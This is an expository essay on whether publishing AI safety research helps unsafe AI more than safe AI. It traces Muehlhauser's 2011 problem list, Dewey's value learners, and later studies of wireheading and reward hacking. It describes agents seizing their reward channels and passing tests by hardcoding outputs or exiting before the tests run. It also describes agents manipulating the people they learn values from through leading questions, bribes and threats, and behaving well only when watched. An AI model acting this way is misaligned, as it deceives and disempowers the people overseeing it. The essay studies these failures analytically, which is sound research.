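# Publishing AI safety research: does work on safe architectures speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI?

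## The question as it was put in 2011

AI safety research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want, or at least do no serious harm. Researchers have argued since at least 2011 about how much of it to publish, because a result that explains how to build a controllable AI may also help somebody else build one that nobody controls. Luke Muehlhauser gave the problem one paragraph in *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), a long post for would-be researchers. He thought that most work on safe designs would make dangerous AI easier to build, but that somebody had to do it anyway.

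### The institute and its vocabulary

Muehlhauser had just become executive director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked out of four apartments. He had arrived as an intern in 2011 and got the job within nine months of his first contact with the institute, as he recounted in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He came to worry that future systems could surpass human intelligence and threaten humanity, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on that risk. In December 2012 it sold its conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence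 Research Institute.

The institute's central term was "Friendly AI", which meant highly capable AI whose goals fit human values. Highly capable AI with goals that don't fit human values is unfriendly, even if it isn't hostile. For example, a machine that pursued a trivial goal very competently and with no regard for people would count as unfriendly. "Safe AI" and "unsafe AI" have the same meanings here.

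People around the institute expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves until they far exceed human ability. In his post, Muehlhauser quoted the researcher Daniel Dewey's summary of the reasoning. Dewey wrote that hardware and software keep improving, with no signs that anyone will stop this. He argued that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI is unlikely to share them unless its builders devote significant resources to engineering them in. He concluded that "a bad AI explosion is our default future", though he thought a good one was probably possible.

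### The list of open problems

Muehlhauser sorted the open problems into three groups. "Safe AI architectures" covered how to build an AI so that people can either confine it securely or give it safe goals. "Safe AI goals" covered which goals those should be, such as whether to derive them from what humans want now or from what they would want after more reflection. "Strategy" included forecasting, arms races, fundraising and relations with governments. He called the list very preliminary and suspected that he had stated every problem on it poorly.

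Ten questions stood under safe architectures:

- Is a transparent, "rationally shaped" AI the only kind that could be safe? The phrase comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Such an AI has explicit beliefs and a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected number. Without a utility function that people can read, Muehlhauser thought, they would struggle to predict what the AI will do.
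- How can an agent that is able to rewrite its own decision procedure make sure that the rewrite will not serve its goals worse? Yudkowsky had argued that existing decision theories stumble here over Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits how far a formal system can vouch for its own proofs.
- How can researchers repair timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's alternative to the standard theories of rational choice? One known bug was the "5-and-10 problem". A commenter under the post spelled it out: an agent that wants money supposes that it will take $5 rather than $10, reasons that a money-maximizer would only do so if $5 were the larger sum, and therefore takes the $5.
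- How can an AI have a utility function over the external world? A reinforcement learner is an agent that maximizes a numerical reward signal, so its goal is the reward and never the state of affairs that its designers wanted to encourage. Muehlhauser pointed to Dewey's "value learners", which would learn from evidence what they ought to maximize.
- How can an agent keep its goals when its concepts change? Suppose that its utility function refers to objects in its first model of the world, and that it later adopts a better model in which those objects do not appear. The old goal may then have no definite meaning.
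- What is the ideal prior? A prior is the set of probabilities with which a reasoner starts, before any evidence. The leading candidate was Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favours simple hypotheses. Muehlhauser wanted a version with a more expressive logic, a correct treatment of the fact that observers only see worlds in which observers exist, and an approximation that a computer could run.
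- How should an AI handle logical uncertainty? Ordinary probability theory covers doubt about facts. An AI will also be unsure of things that follow from what it already knows, such as the result of a calculation too long to finish.
- What is the best computable approximation to perfect Bayesian reasoning, that is, to revising probabilities exactly as the evidence requires? Exact methods take too much computing time in the general case, and so do guaranteed approximations.
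- Can anyone build a safely confined AI, including an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions? Muehlhauser cited the philosopher David Chalmers for the difficulty that a perfectly sealed AI is useless, since people must at least be able to observe it.
- Towards which designs and intermediate goals will advanced AIs tend, whatever their final goals? Omohundro's suggestions included self-protection and the acquisition of resources.

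At least half of these questions have no particular connection with safety. A better prior, a workable treatment of logical uncertainty and a faster approximation to Bayesian reasoning would improve an AI with any goal. Muehlhauser said he wanted the better prior because a Friendly AI needs an accurate picture of the world to do friendly things, "if we can figure out how to give it friendly goals". That accuracy would be just as useful to an AI without friendly goals.

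### The publication passage

The paragraph about publishing is third among the twelve strategy questions. Muehlhauser asked which open problems are safe to discuss and which are potentially very dangerous, recalled a recent dispute over whether a scientist should publish his work on a deadly virus, and said that the question was especially thorny for AI. His argument has three premises:

1. Most of the work on safe architectures, if somebody completes it, will bring both friendly and unfriendly AI closer.
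2. That work will make unfriendly AI, in particular, easier to build (the acceleration claim).
3. Nobody can build friendly AI of any kind without that work, so if nobody does it, only unfriendly AI can be built (the necessity claim).

He hedged in two places. He applied the first two premises to "most" of the architecture work, without naming the exceptions, and he introduced the necessity claim with "it looks like".

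Together, the premises create a dilemma. Researchers who work on friendly AI hasten the unfriendly AI they fear. If they refrain, they may delay unfriendly AI, but it can still arrive without their help, and they give up the only alternative, because friendly AI depends on their work.

The acceleration claim and the necessity claim can both be true, although work that only friendly AI requires would seem to matter more to the friendly side. Muehlhauser did not explain why unfriendly AI should gain "in particular", but his division of the problems suggests an answer. A team that wants a friendly AI still faces every question under "safe AI goals" once it has a sound architecture. A team that does not care about those questions can put in whatever goal it likes and start, so the work can help it more in the short run.

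The dilemma also assumes that someone will develop advanced AI, which none of the three premises states. Muehlhauser wrote that without the work only unfriendly AI *can* be developed, which leaves open the possibility that nobody will develop advanced AI. Dewey addresses this possibility in his summary, saying there is no sign that development will stop. A reader who thinks governments could halt development may accept all three premises and still think the dilemma can be avoided.

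Elsewhere in the post, Muehlhauser noted a similar dilemma with whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software. It might one day let uploaded people work on Friendly AI, but the research might first produce dangerous AI modelled on the brain.

### Doing, publishing and sharing

The paragraph begins with what is safe to discuss, moves to whether a scientist should publish, and ends with work that somebody must do. It mixes three decisions: whether to do a piece of research, whether to publish it, and whom to tell about it if it isn't published.

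The acceleration claim applies only when a result reaches someone who would build unfriendly AI, whether through a journal, a leak or the researcher's own careless project. The necessity claim requires only that the result exists and that the builders of a friendly AI have it. Someone could therefore accept both claims and conclude that researchers should do the work but keep it secret. The researchers would then have to decide whom to tell. Unless the people who hold the result expect to build the first advanced AI themselves, they have to show it to whoever will, and each additional reader could leak it.

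In other statements from these years, Muehlhauser drew the line on what to publish in several places. When a questioner in the video hoped for a rigorous textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within fifteen years, he welcomed the idea but said the book should not explain how to build highly dangerous AI systems. In the same talk he praised open research. Yudkowsky had blogged about unsolved problems in decision theory, readers had proposed solutions and improved on one another's, and the work had continued through a workshop and a mailing list. Muehlhauser's objections to academic journals were about reviewers' biases, the hours spent on polishing, and delays of four months to two years, not about secrecy. Yet two of the ten architecture problems are in decision theory, so the institute was encouraging public work on a topic from the group that he said would mostly help unfriendly AI.

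A few months later he favoured more secrecy. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, wrote that the institute should keep much of its technical research agenda secret, but that some of it was safe to explain so that a broad research community could contribute. He proposed a formal document on the safe part and estimated that it would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other researchers. His examples of problems that were safe to explain do not follow the divisions of the earlier post. Two concern the mathematics of human goals and one the economics of self-improving systems, topics he had put under goals and strategy. But he also listed a version of Solomonoff induction in a stronger logic, which he had put under safe architectures as part of the search for an ideal prior. He gave no test for deciding which problems were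 safe to explain.

One commenter doubted that even the goal problems were harmless. He wrote that mathematically defining a utility function over real things in the world would be a step towards catastrophe, because the AI systems of the day were safe only as long as they could not pursue such a goal. He also thought that anyone was unlikely to manage it. His objection shows that informed readers could disagree about whether solving the same problem would contribute to safety or supply a missing part of a dangerous AI.

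Publishing a question can be risky even if the answer isn't published. In a short post, *Open Problems*, Muehlhauser argued for defining the problems of Friendly AI in public. A commenter replied that the Manhattan Project would never have released a list of questions whose answers would let someone build a nuclear bomb, and asked whether the institute had given up its traditional secrecy and, if so, why. Muehlhauser answered that he planned to publish problem definitions that decrease existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) and hoped not to publish any that increase it. The commenter pressed him, saying that some advances that seem harmless might turn out to be dangerous. Muehlhauser said that he had no more substantive answer yet and knew of no change in strategy. His stated aim gives researchers no way to tell which definitions would decrease the risk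 and which would increase it, which was the commenter's concern.

Muehlhauser restated the problem in a follow-up list of strategic questions, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard", which means a risk of harm from spreading true information. He now asked directly whether it was safe to discuss decision theories, and whether it was safe to discuss certain strategic questions, such as those about government intervention. He also asked how much a Friendly AI team would have to spend on security, which matters mainly to people who intend to do the work and restrict who sees it.

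### What became of the list

A note at the top of the 2011 post now says that it is "very out-of-date" and directs readers to MIRI's research page. Some of the architecture problems remained part of MIRI's research long after the post. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a later agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, kept decision theory and logical uncertainty as headings, alongside realistic world-models, and put the specification of values in a separate section. This is close to Muehlhauser's split between architectures and goals.

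MIRI eventually lost confidence in such research, and in its January 2024 strategy update it judged it very unlikely that the field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) still supported some technical research but focused mainly on policymakers and the public. It considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments joined in an international effort to suspend frontier AI research. MIRI had thus come to favor stopping AI development, which the 2011 argument had treated as impossible.

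The publication question has stayed relevant longer than the list because its premises do not depend on the ten problems. They apply to any research on building an AI that people can direct or contain, whatever the current methods, and to anyone deciding what to do with the results. Muehlhauser did little to defend the premises. He gave no argument for the acceleration claim and only one citation, to Dewey's paper, for the necessity claim.

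## Dewey's 2011 paper and the claim that the work is necessary

Muehlhauser cited Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) for the claim that the work is necessary. Dewey argued that a highly capable AI should not have reward as its goal, and he proposed the value learner instead. His conclusion is narrower than Muehlhauser's, and later researchers found gaps in his proposal.

### Three ways to score an action

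Dewey started from AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI takes every possible future into account, so no computer could run it, but it shows what a very capable reinforcement learner would aim at.

An agent in this framework acts, receives an observation, acts again, and so on. The record of its actions and observations is its history. In slightly simplified notation, e is the history so far, a is an action that the agent could take next, and h is a complete history that runs to the end of the agent's life. The reward maximizer gives each action this score:

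V(a) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) · R(h)

P(h | e, a) is the probability of the complete history h, given the history so far, e, and the action a. Every observation includes a reward, and R(h) is the sum of all the rewards in h. The agent multiplies P(h | e, a) by R(h) for every possible h, and Σₕ denotes the sum of the results. V(a) is therefore the expected total reward after action a, and the agent takes the action with the highest V.

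Dewey's observation-utility maximizer differs in one term:

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) · u(h)

In this formula, the utility function u assigns a number to each complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The designers choose u, so they can give a low number to a history in which the agent collected large rewards by cheating. If they want a clean river, they must define u so that it estimates from the history whether the river is clean. Muehlhauser had asked in his list for a utility function over the external world, but u depends on the world only through the agent's actions and observations.

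Somebody still has to write u, and nobody knows how to write down everything that people value. The value learner is Dewey's answer to that difficulty:

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) · Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h)

The agent now has a pool of candidate utility functions. P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right one, given everything that happens in h, and Σᵤ sums over the candidates. Each history's score is the average of the candidates' scores for it, weighted by each candidate's probability. The designers no longer have to state the right values, but they have to supply the pool and the rule P(u | h), which determines what counts as evidence about values.

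The weights depend on the complete history h, so they reflect whatever the agent will learn later. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about the paper, shows why this matters with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to either its owner's home or the office. The drone initially considers the two equally likely to be correct, and it can find out where the owner is by giving up a little utility. If it judged the plan by its present weights, delivering to either place would be worth half as much as a correct delivery, so it would see no benefit in finding out. If it judges the plan by the weights it will have afterwards, it expects the full value of a correct delivery minus the small loss.

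### Why reward is the wrong goal

People train a reinforcement learner by giving it reward when it does what they want. Reward goes together with human goals only because the trainers have connected them. The reward maximizer's formula contains only rewards, so breaking the connection does not in itself lower its score. Doing so can raise the score considerably, because the agent no longer has to work for its reward and people can no longer withhold it. Dewey concluded that a sufficiently capable reward maximizer will try to break the connection between its rewards and human goals. When an agent does this by taking control of the reward signal, researchers call it wireheading.

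The problem gets worse as agents become more capable. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program has to win to get its reward, but a far more intelligent one could alter its sensors so that it always receives 1. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a case of this kind, on the grounds that wireheading is almost by definition the rational choice for a reinforcement learner.

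Dewey was a little more cautious in his abstract, where he wrote that AI systems based on reinforcement learning "will often work at cross-purposes to us". The word "often" allows for agents that are too weak to tamper with anything.

Suppose a reward maximizer can either do its task, for a reward of 10, or seize the reward channel, for a reward of 100 (the numbers are invented). It will seize the channel. Its designers could make that risky, but if a failed attempt earns no reward, seizing the channel still has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of success is above one in ten. A more capable agent will have a better chance of success.

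Now suppose that a value learner has the same two options and two candidate utility functions, u₁ with probability 0.8 and u₂ with probability 0.2:

| Action | Worth under u₁ | Worth under u₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (do the task) | 10 | 4 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 |
| B (seize the channel) | 0 | 2 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |

The value learner picks A. The reward of 100 does not enter the calculation, because neither candidate counts reward as valuable. But the example assumes that the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2 whichever action the agent takes. Most of the problems that later researchers found with value learners arise when the agent's actions can change those probabilities.

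### What the citation supports

Muehlhauser's "Dewey 2011" refers to *Learning What to Value*. Elsewhere in the same post, he quoted the description in its abstract of value learners as agents that "can be designed to learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function".

The paper does not discuss publication. Dewey wrote that value learning is not a full safe design and that better frameworks likely exist, so he did not claim to have found the only route to a safe AI. An earlier draft made an even more modest claim. Tyler (2011) copied the draft's abstract into *Learning What to Value*, a Usenet thread named after the paper. In that abstract, Dewey concluded that the design conditions on value learners were "in some ways less demanding" than those on other approaches, which leaves open that the other approaches could work.

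The paper supports the claim that reward maximization is unsuitable as the goal of a very capable agent. Muehlhauser's necessity claim covers most of the ten problems on his list, but Dewey's argument bears on only one of them, how to give an AI a goal other than reward. It gives no reason to think that a safe AI also needs a repaired timeless decision theory or a theory of logical uncertainty. Muehlhauser himself called the paper only a first step on the problem it does address.

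Muehlhauser's dilemma also depends on somebody being able to build extremely capable AI without the safety work. Dewey was motivated by the prospect of such AI, which he took from the mathematician I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion. He did not set out to show that reinforcement learning would produce it.

Muehlhauser raised a doubt about this. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, he and Louie Helm cited Dewey more narrowly, for the risk that a reinforcement learner hijacks its own reward function and for the idea of a goal system built on a utility function. They added that a reinforcement learner might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. If that were right, leaving the architecture work undone might prevent superintelligent AI, at least through reinforcement learning, and the dilemma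 would be much weaker. This argument is harder to rely on now because developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which have achieved strong results across benchmarks and competitions, as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes.

### Is a value learner a new kind of agent?

The value learner's and reward maximizer's formulas are both special cases of the observation-utility maximizer's formula. For any complete history h, the inner sum in the value learner's formula, Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h), is a single number. The sum is therefore a function from histories to numbers, just like the utility function in the observation-utility maximizer's formula. *Value learners & wireheading* makes this point when it says that a rule for changing the utility function based on the history "just gives you back a utility function". For the reward maximizer, u(h) equals R(h).

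Dewey contributed a way of specifying a goal and left the machinery for predicting and choosing unchanged. This weakens the interpretation that a safe AI requires a wholly new design. It also shows how much the proposal leaves undone, since a badly chosen P(u | h) could make the value learner very similar to a reward maximizer.

Curt Welch, who replied in Tyler's thread on the day it opened, thought any value learner that somebody actually built would wirehead. A real machine needs hardware to calculate the expected value of each action, so one can regard it as two machines, one that produces a number and another that picks actions to make the number large. An intelligent enough agent could tamper with the part that produces the number, just as it could with a reward signal. Tyler disagreed that all such systems would wirehead, but he thought ones like Dewey's probably would unless their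 builders took special care.

Welch's objection applies to some machines but not others. Suppose an agent could rewire its calculator to always output the maximum. If it chooses whatever will make the calculator's *future* output highest, it will rewire it. If it instead uses its *present* calculator to score the predicted results, it will give rewiring a low score, because nothing useful would get done. Dewey's formula describes the second kind of agent, since u scores the history and no term represents the calculator's later output. Builders would still have to make sure that the physical machine follows the formula, and Dewey offered no method for that.

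Approximating a value learner causes a further problem. No machine can sum over every complete history, so a real value learner would have to stop somewhere, perhaps N steps ahead. *Value learners & wireheading* argues that such an agent would have a reason to modify itself so that at the next step it looks only N − 1 steps ahead, then N − 2. The agent gives no weight to anything past its original horizon, and a later version with a fresh N-step horizon would spend effort on those things. The post concludes that value learners have good properties in theory but are "computationally unrealistic and do not play well with approximation".

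### Agents that influence what they learn

A value learner gets its values from evidence, and its actions affect what evidence it gets. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out when this gives the agent a reason to interfere.

His example is an agent that gives equal probability to two views of what is valuable, baking cakes or causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which view is right. Suppose it already predicts that the programmer will answer "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes, bake one, and score 1. If it does not ask, it remains undecided, causes three deaths, and scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The second score is higher, so it does not ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have given up other things of value to get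 the answer.

The fault is that the agent can predict which way its values will move but has not already moved them. A Bayesian reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will favour a hypothesis already favours it today. Armstrong proposed the same rule for values and called it "conservation of expected ethics". Under this rule, no action may change the *expected* future probability of any utility function. The agent can still learn, since an answer may move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as both outcomes are equally likely beforehand.

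Dewey had anticipated part of this. *Value learners & wireheading* reports his remark that an agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of one utility function if the distribution over them is well behaved. Armstrong showed that a simple version of this rule is not enough. In his example, an agent does not know whether cake or death is moral. It can make either three of one or one of the other, but does not yet know which is easier, and it expects a reliable source to say that the *harder* option is the moral one. Cake and death each keep a 0.5 probability of being moral, so the rule holds. But the agent expects a utility of 1.5 if it avoids the source and 1 if it listens, so it avoids the source. Armstrong therefore required the rule to hold conditional on every fact. He was not sure how to build an agent that satisfies this, or whether the requirement was too strict to be useful.

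A capable agent could interfere in many ways. Armstrong mentioned asking leading questions, picking a moment when the respondent is tired, offering bribes, making threats, and taking over the communication channel. None of these is possible in the illustration above, where the values are fixed at 0.8 and 0.2.

Armstrong also described an alternative that does not use probabilities over values. When a signal tells the agent to switch from one utility function to another, the agent receives a correction term that exactly cancels its expected gain or loss from the switch, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the switch. However, before the switch, the agent will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. He thought this could be undesirable, though indifference requires it.

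### Keeping the reward signal

Everitt and Hutter described Dewey's suggestion and some others as "speculative or vague", and tried to make the idea concrete without giving up reward. Reward is convenient because people can train an agent by rewarding results they like. In their approach, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. If it observes reward r in state s, it rules out every function that gives s a value other than r.

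On its own this achieves nothing, because after the update every remaining function gives the state the value r. The expected utility therefore always equals the reward, and an agent that maximizes one maximizes the other. In their chess example, the agent gives probability 2/3 to the correct view that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the view that losing is worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 on both. Its best plan is to lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1, because the update then leaves only the false view that losing is worth 1.

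Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may consider. The agent's model of the environment gives probabilities for the reward it will observe, and its probabilities over utility functions give probabilities for the reward it ought to observe. An action is permitted only if the two sets agree. A rigged sensor will report 1 with certainty after a loss, but the utility functions give that report a probability of only 1/3, so the restriction excludes the plan. Under the remaining actions, losing scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the neutral position scores 0. Everitt and Hutter proved that the restricted agent has no incentive to wirehead. In their toy model with twenty states, the ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with a falsified reward of 3. The restricted agent kept to the permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with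 an honest signal.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two sets of probabilities agree whenever nobody has tampered with the signal, and Everitt and Hutter left open how designers could reliably ensure this. Still, their result limits what Dewey's argument can show. The argument counts against an agent whose goal is reward, but people may still be able to use reward to teach an agent.

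### Can developers make reinforcement learning safe?

Developers now face a more practical version of the question. They already train their systems with reinforcement learning, and want to know whether better rewards, better tests and added safeguards can make those systems safe, or whether safety requires a different architecture.

Dewey's argument does not transfer directly to models trained by reinforcement learning. His reward maximizer calculates expected reward and acts on the result. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earned reward more likely, but the resulting model need not represent reward at all. It may have learned to do the task, to exploit a flaw in how its trainers score the task, or some mixture of the two. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether capable models end up seeking control of their rewards.

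*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* gives clear evidence of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The paper revisits a set of small test worlds from 2017. Frontier models systematically earned high observed reward there while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives, even without training on those tasks. Further reinforcement learning did not correct the failures. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents likely attacked another company's systems, is evidence that reward hacking persists outside small test worlds.

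There is less evidence for the specific behaviour that Dewey predicted, tampering with the reward itself, or wireheading. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) lists experiments in which language models did this "under constructed conditions", and notes that the field has no theory of when and why it occurs. According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), the reward hacking observed today calls for more careful specification of rewards, while wireheading calls for architectures in which agents cannot come to control their reward signals. This is close to Dewey's position, but it makes the case for a new architecture depend on a problem that has so far been seen mostly in experiments.

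Attempts to limit the damage through training alone have had mixed success. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests one of them. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping that if it learned to hack, it would not become misaligned in other ways. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by hardcoding the expected outputs. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

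Safeguards inside the learning process look more promising, at least on a small scale. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) added a check to standard learning algorithms. When an agent has a new experience whose reward differs from what it predicted, the program forecasts two short training runs, one with that experience and one without. It scores both resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of value, which it holds fixed, and discards the experience if including it would lower the score. One can answer Welch in the same way, since the agent judges a change by its current standard rather than the one it would have afterwards.

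In one of their test worlds, an agent is supposed to push a box up, but a faulty cell gives a bonus of 5 each time the agent steps on it, and the highest-scoring strategy moves the box down. The unprotected agent exploited the cell, while the protected agent kept pushing the box up. Across four such worlds and three simulated robots, the protected agents performed about as well as agents that had access to the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues also proved that if the value estimate is never wrong by more than ε, the check will not admit an experience that lowers true performance by more than 2ε.

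To get these results, the agent needs some initial data that contains no hacking. The researchers obtained it for the small test worlds by building copies with the loophole removed. In most experiments, they also let the check use the true rules of the environment. Nobody can yet supply a loophole-free copy of the tasks that a general-purpose language model performs, and ε is not guaranteed to be small.

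*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) suggests that reward hacking may be impossible to eliminate. It argues that any finite system of evaluation leaves some aspects of quality unmeasured, so optimization will neglect them, and that developers should instead try to reduce reward hacking where the risk is high. If this is right, a new architecture may not fully solve the problem either. A value learner would also have finite evidence about what people want, and so would a system trained with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which already learns what to reward from people's judgements. Some researchers would avoid the problem by not building agents. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, for example, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

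Whether safe-architecture work is necessary depends largely on what counts as such work. Read broadly, the term covers any research on how to build an AI that keeps its intended goal. This includes the check that Opryshko and colleagues built, which isn't a new architecture but puts into practice an idea that theorists discussed in 2011 and 2012. The broad claim is very plausible even with little support from Dewey, because ordinary reward training keeps producing systems that exploit their rewards, and somebody has to work out how to prevent it. Nobody has shown the narrower claim that a safe AI requires a replacement for reinforcement learning, and perhaps solutions to most of Muehlhauser's ten problems. None of the experiments described here compares a conventional system with a working value learner of similar ability, so they cannot show that the replacement would be safer.

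### From necessity to publication

Even the narrow reading would not settle whether to publish, because the builders of a safe AI could get the results privately. Arguing from necessity to publication also requires the premise that these builders are unlikely to get a sound result unless outsiders can see it. The history of Dewey's paper somewhat supports this premise. Welch raised the problem of physical tampering within a day of reading a draft. Armstrong found that a value learner may avoid learning its values, and Everitt and Hutter found that using reward as evidence does not stop an agent from falsifying it. A small group working in secret might have missed all of these problems. But value learning in Dewey's form was an equation that no computer could run, so publishing it gave away little that anyone could use. Publishing a method that works could do much more harm.

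## How a result about safe design can help someone build unsafe AI

Dewey's equations were too abstract to help anyone build an AI, so the acceleration claim must rest on work that is easier to use. Such work could help an unsafe project in at least four ways. Safety researchers may produce a component that is useful for any goal, or remove an obstacle that kept a company from releasing a system. They may also build up a field whose members go on to more dangerous problems, or build a complete system that somebody else runs without its safeguards.

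### A component that serves any goal

Every capable AI has to predict the results of its actions. Dewey's reward maximizer and value learner do this in the same way, so a better prediction method for one also works for the other. An unsafe project can therefore use a theorem or algorithm that a researcher developed for a safe design.

Other safety results offer much less to an unsafe project. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used interval arithmetic as an analogy for such results in the institute's 2018 strategy update. Computers normally round numbers as they calculate, and the user doesn't see how large the error has become. In interval arithmetic, each operation takes a lower and an upper bound and returns bounds on the result. For example, the square root of a number between 3.99 and 4.01 lies between about 1.997 and 2.003. Working out such a system takes careful thought,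 and its only benefit is that users know the error is no larger than they assumed. It doesn't make calculations faster, so discovering it carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which modern AI depends.

Soares's other analogy is probability theory. Probability theory alone can't classify pictures of cats, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. But it was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. Soares thought MIRI should spread results that resemble interval arithmetic as widely as possible, so that AI developers would adopt them. He was much less sure about spreading results that resemble probability theory.

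Muehlhauser's ten architecture problems divide roughly as follows:

| Problem | Closer analogy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal prior | Probability theory | Better predictions help with any goal |
| Logical uncertainty | Probability theory | Any AI faces calculations that it cannot finish |
| Approximate Bayesian reasoning | Probability theory | A faster method saves computing time at once |
| Decision theory | Probability theory, but disputed | It may repair designs that would otherwise fail |
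| Utility function over the world | Probability theory | It lets an AI pursue bad real-world goals as well as good ones |
| Safe self-modification | Some of both | It protects whatever goal the AI has and may allow more self-improvement |
| Keeping goals when concepts change | Some of both | It protects bad goals as well as good ones |
| Transparent design | Interval arithmetic | People can check the system, perhaps at some cost in performance |
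| Secure confinement | Interval arithmetic | It restricts a system without improving it |
| Tendencies of advanced AIs | Interval arithmetic | It helps people foresee dangers, not build systems |

The risk is hardest to judge for decision theory. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had proposed a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, argued in 2012 that getting decision theory right might be important for building some kinds of unfriendly AI. He saw reason to expect AIXI to fail because its decision theory was wrong, and he thought the people trying to make a practical version of it had not noticed. If so, a published correction could help them succeed. The opposite view is that decision theory matters mainly for understanding what an AI will do, and that working engineers can ignore it.

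The acceleration claim has had one partial test. After 2011, MIRI's researchers found an answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. Their method, logical induction, assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that the institute "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though it involved no practical engineering. In 2018, Soares reported that machine learning researchers were not using it. This is only mild evidence against the acceleration claim, because probability theory also existed long before anyone used it to build a neural network.

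Soares thought this delay also made it very difficult to sort results in advance, because a researcher may need to guess which ideas will follow from an insight five or ten years later. He added that the danger is smaller if highly capable AI is close, since there would be little time to turn a new theory into a new technique. The danger is greater for more ambitious research. In 2018, for example, MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent that was as broadly applicable but easier to align. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network, adjusts the network in small steps to reduce its errors. Soares didn't expect the alternative to compete with existing methods on speed or efficiency, but a broadly applicable optimization method is by definition useful for many goals.

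Anyone who knows a theorem can reuse it. The only ways to stop a safety result from helping careless developers build unsafe AI are to keep it from them or to choose problems whose solutions resemble interval arithmetic. MIRI moved towards the first approach in 2018, when it began keeping most of its results internal by default.

### Removing an obstacle to deployment

A company may have a capable system that it cannot sell because the system ignores instructions, insults customers or does things nobody asked for. A safety method that fixes these faults may add little to the system's underlying ability, but it lets the company release the system sooner, and the revenue can pay for a more capable successor. RLHF is the main example of such a method. The released system can still be unsafe, because the company had a commercial reason to fix only the faults that kept the system off the market.

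Wei Dai developed a version of this argument in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He called a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and so are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls into a common blind spot, so they may allow deployment without solving it. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk because, like work on capabilities, it brings deployment forward.

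Suppose an AI has two faults. It often misunderstands instructions, which every customer notices, and it behaves well only when people are watching, which nobody has discovered. The company won't release the AI until someone fixes the first fault. If that takes three years, researchers have three years to find the second before release. If a safety team fixes the first fault in one year, the company releases the AI two years earlier, and researchers have only that one year.

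The example depends on the company waiting to deploy its AI until the visible problem is solved. One reader of Dai's post doubted that it would wait, and expected competition to make companies deploy an AI even if researchers had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. In that case, solving the visible problem would make the AI safer without hastening deployment. Another reader objected that Dai gave no examples of either kind of problem.

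The doubt is more convincing for some faults than for others. Customers won't pay for an AI that can't follow instructions, so the company has to wait, whether or not its leaders care about safety. But it may release an AI whose faults only endanger outsiders. Dai's argument therefore applies best to research that makes AI systems obedient and reliable enough to sell.

Secrecy doesn't reliably block this route. A company's own safety team can develop a method, keep it secret, and still bring forward the release of the company's system. A regulator or the company's leaders could block the route by requiring a search for less visible faults before release. A reply under *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* suggests that deciding only on the basis of visible problems may itself be the most important illegible problem, because leaders probably don't realize they shouldn't do it.

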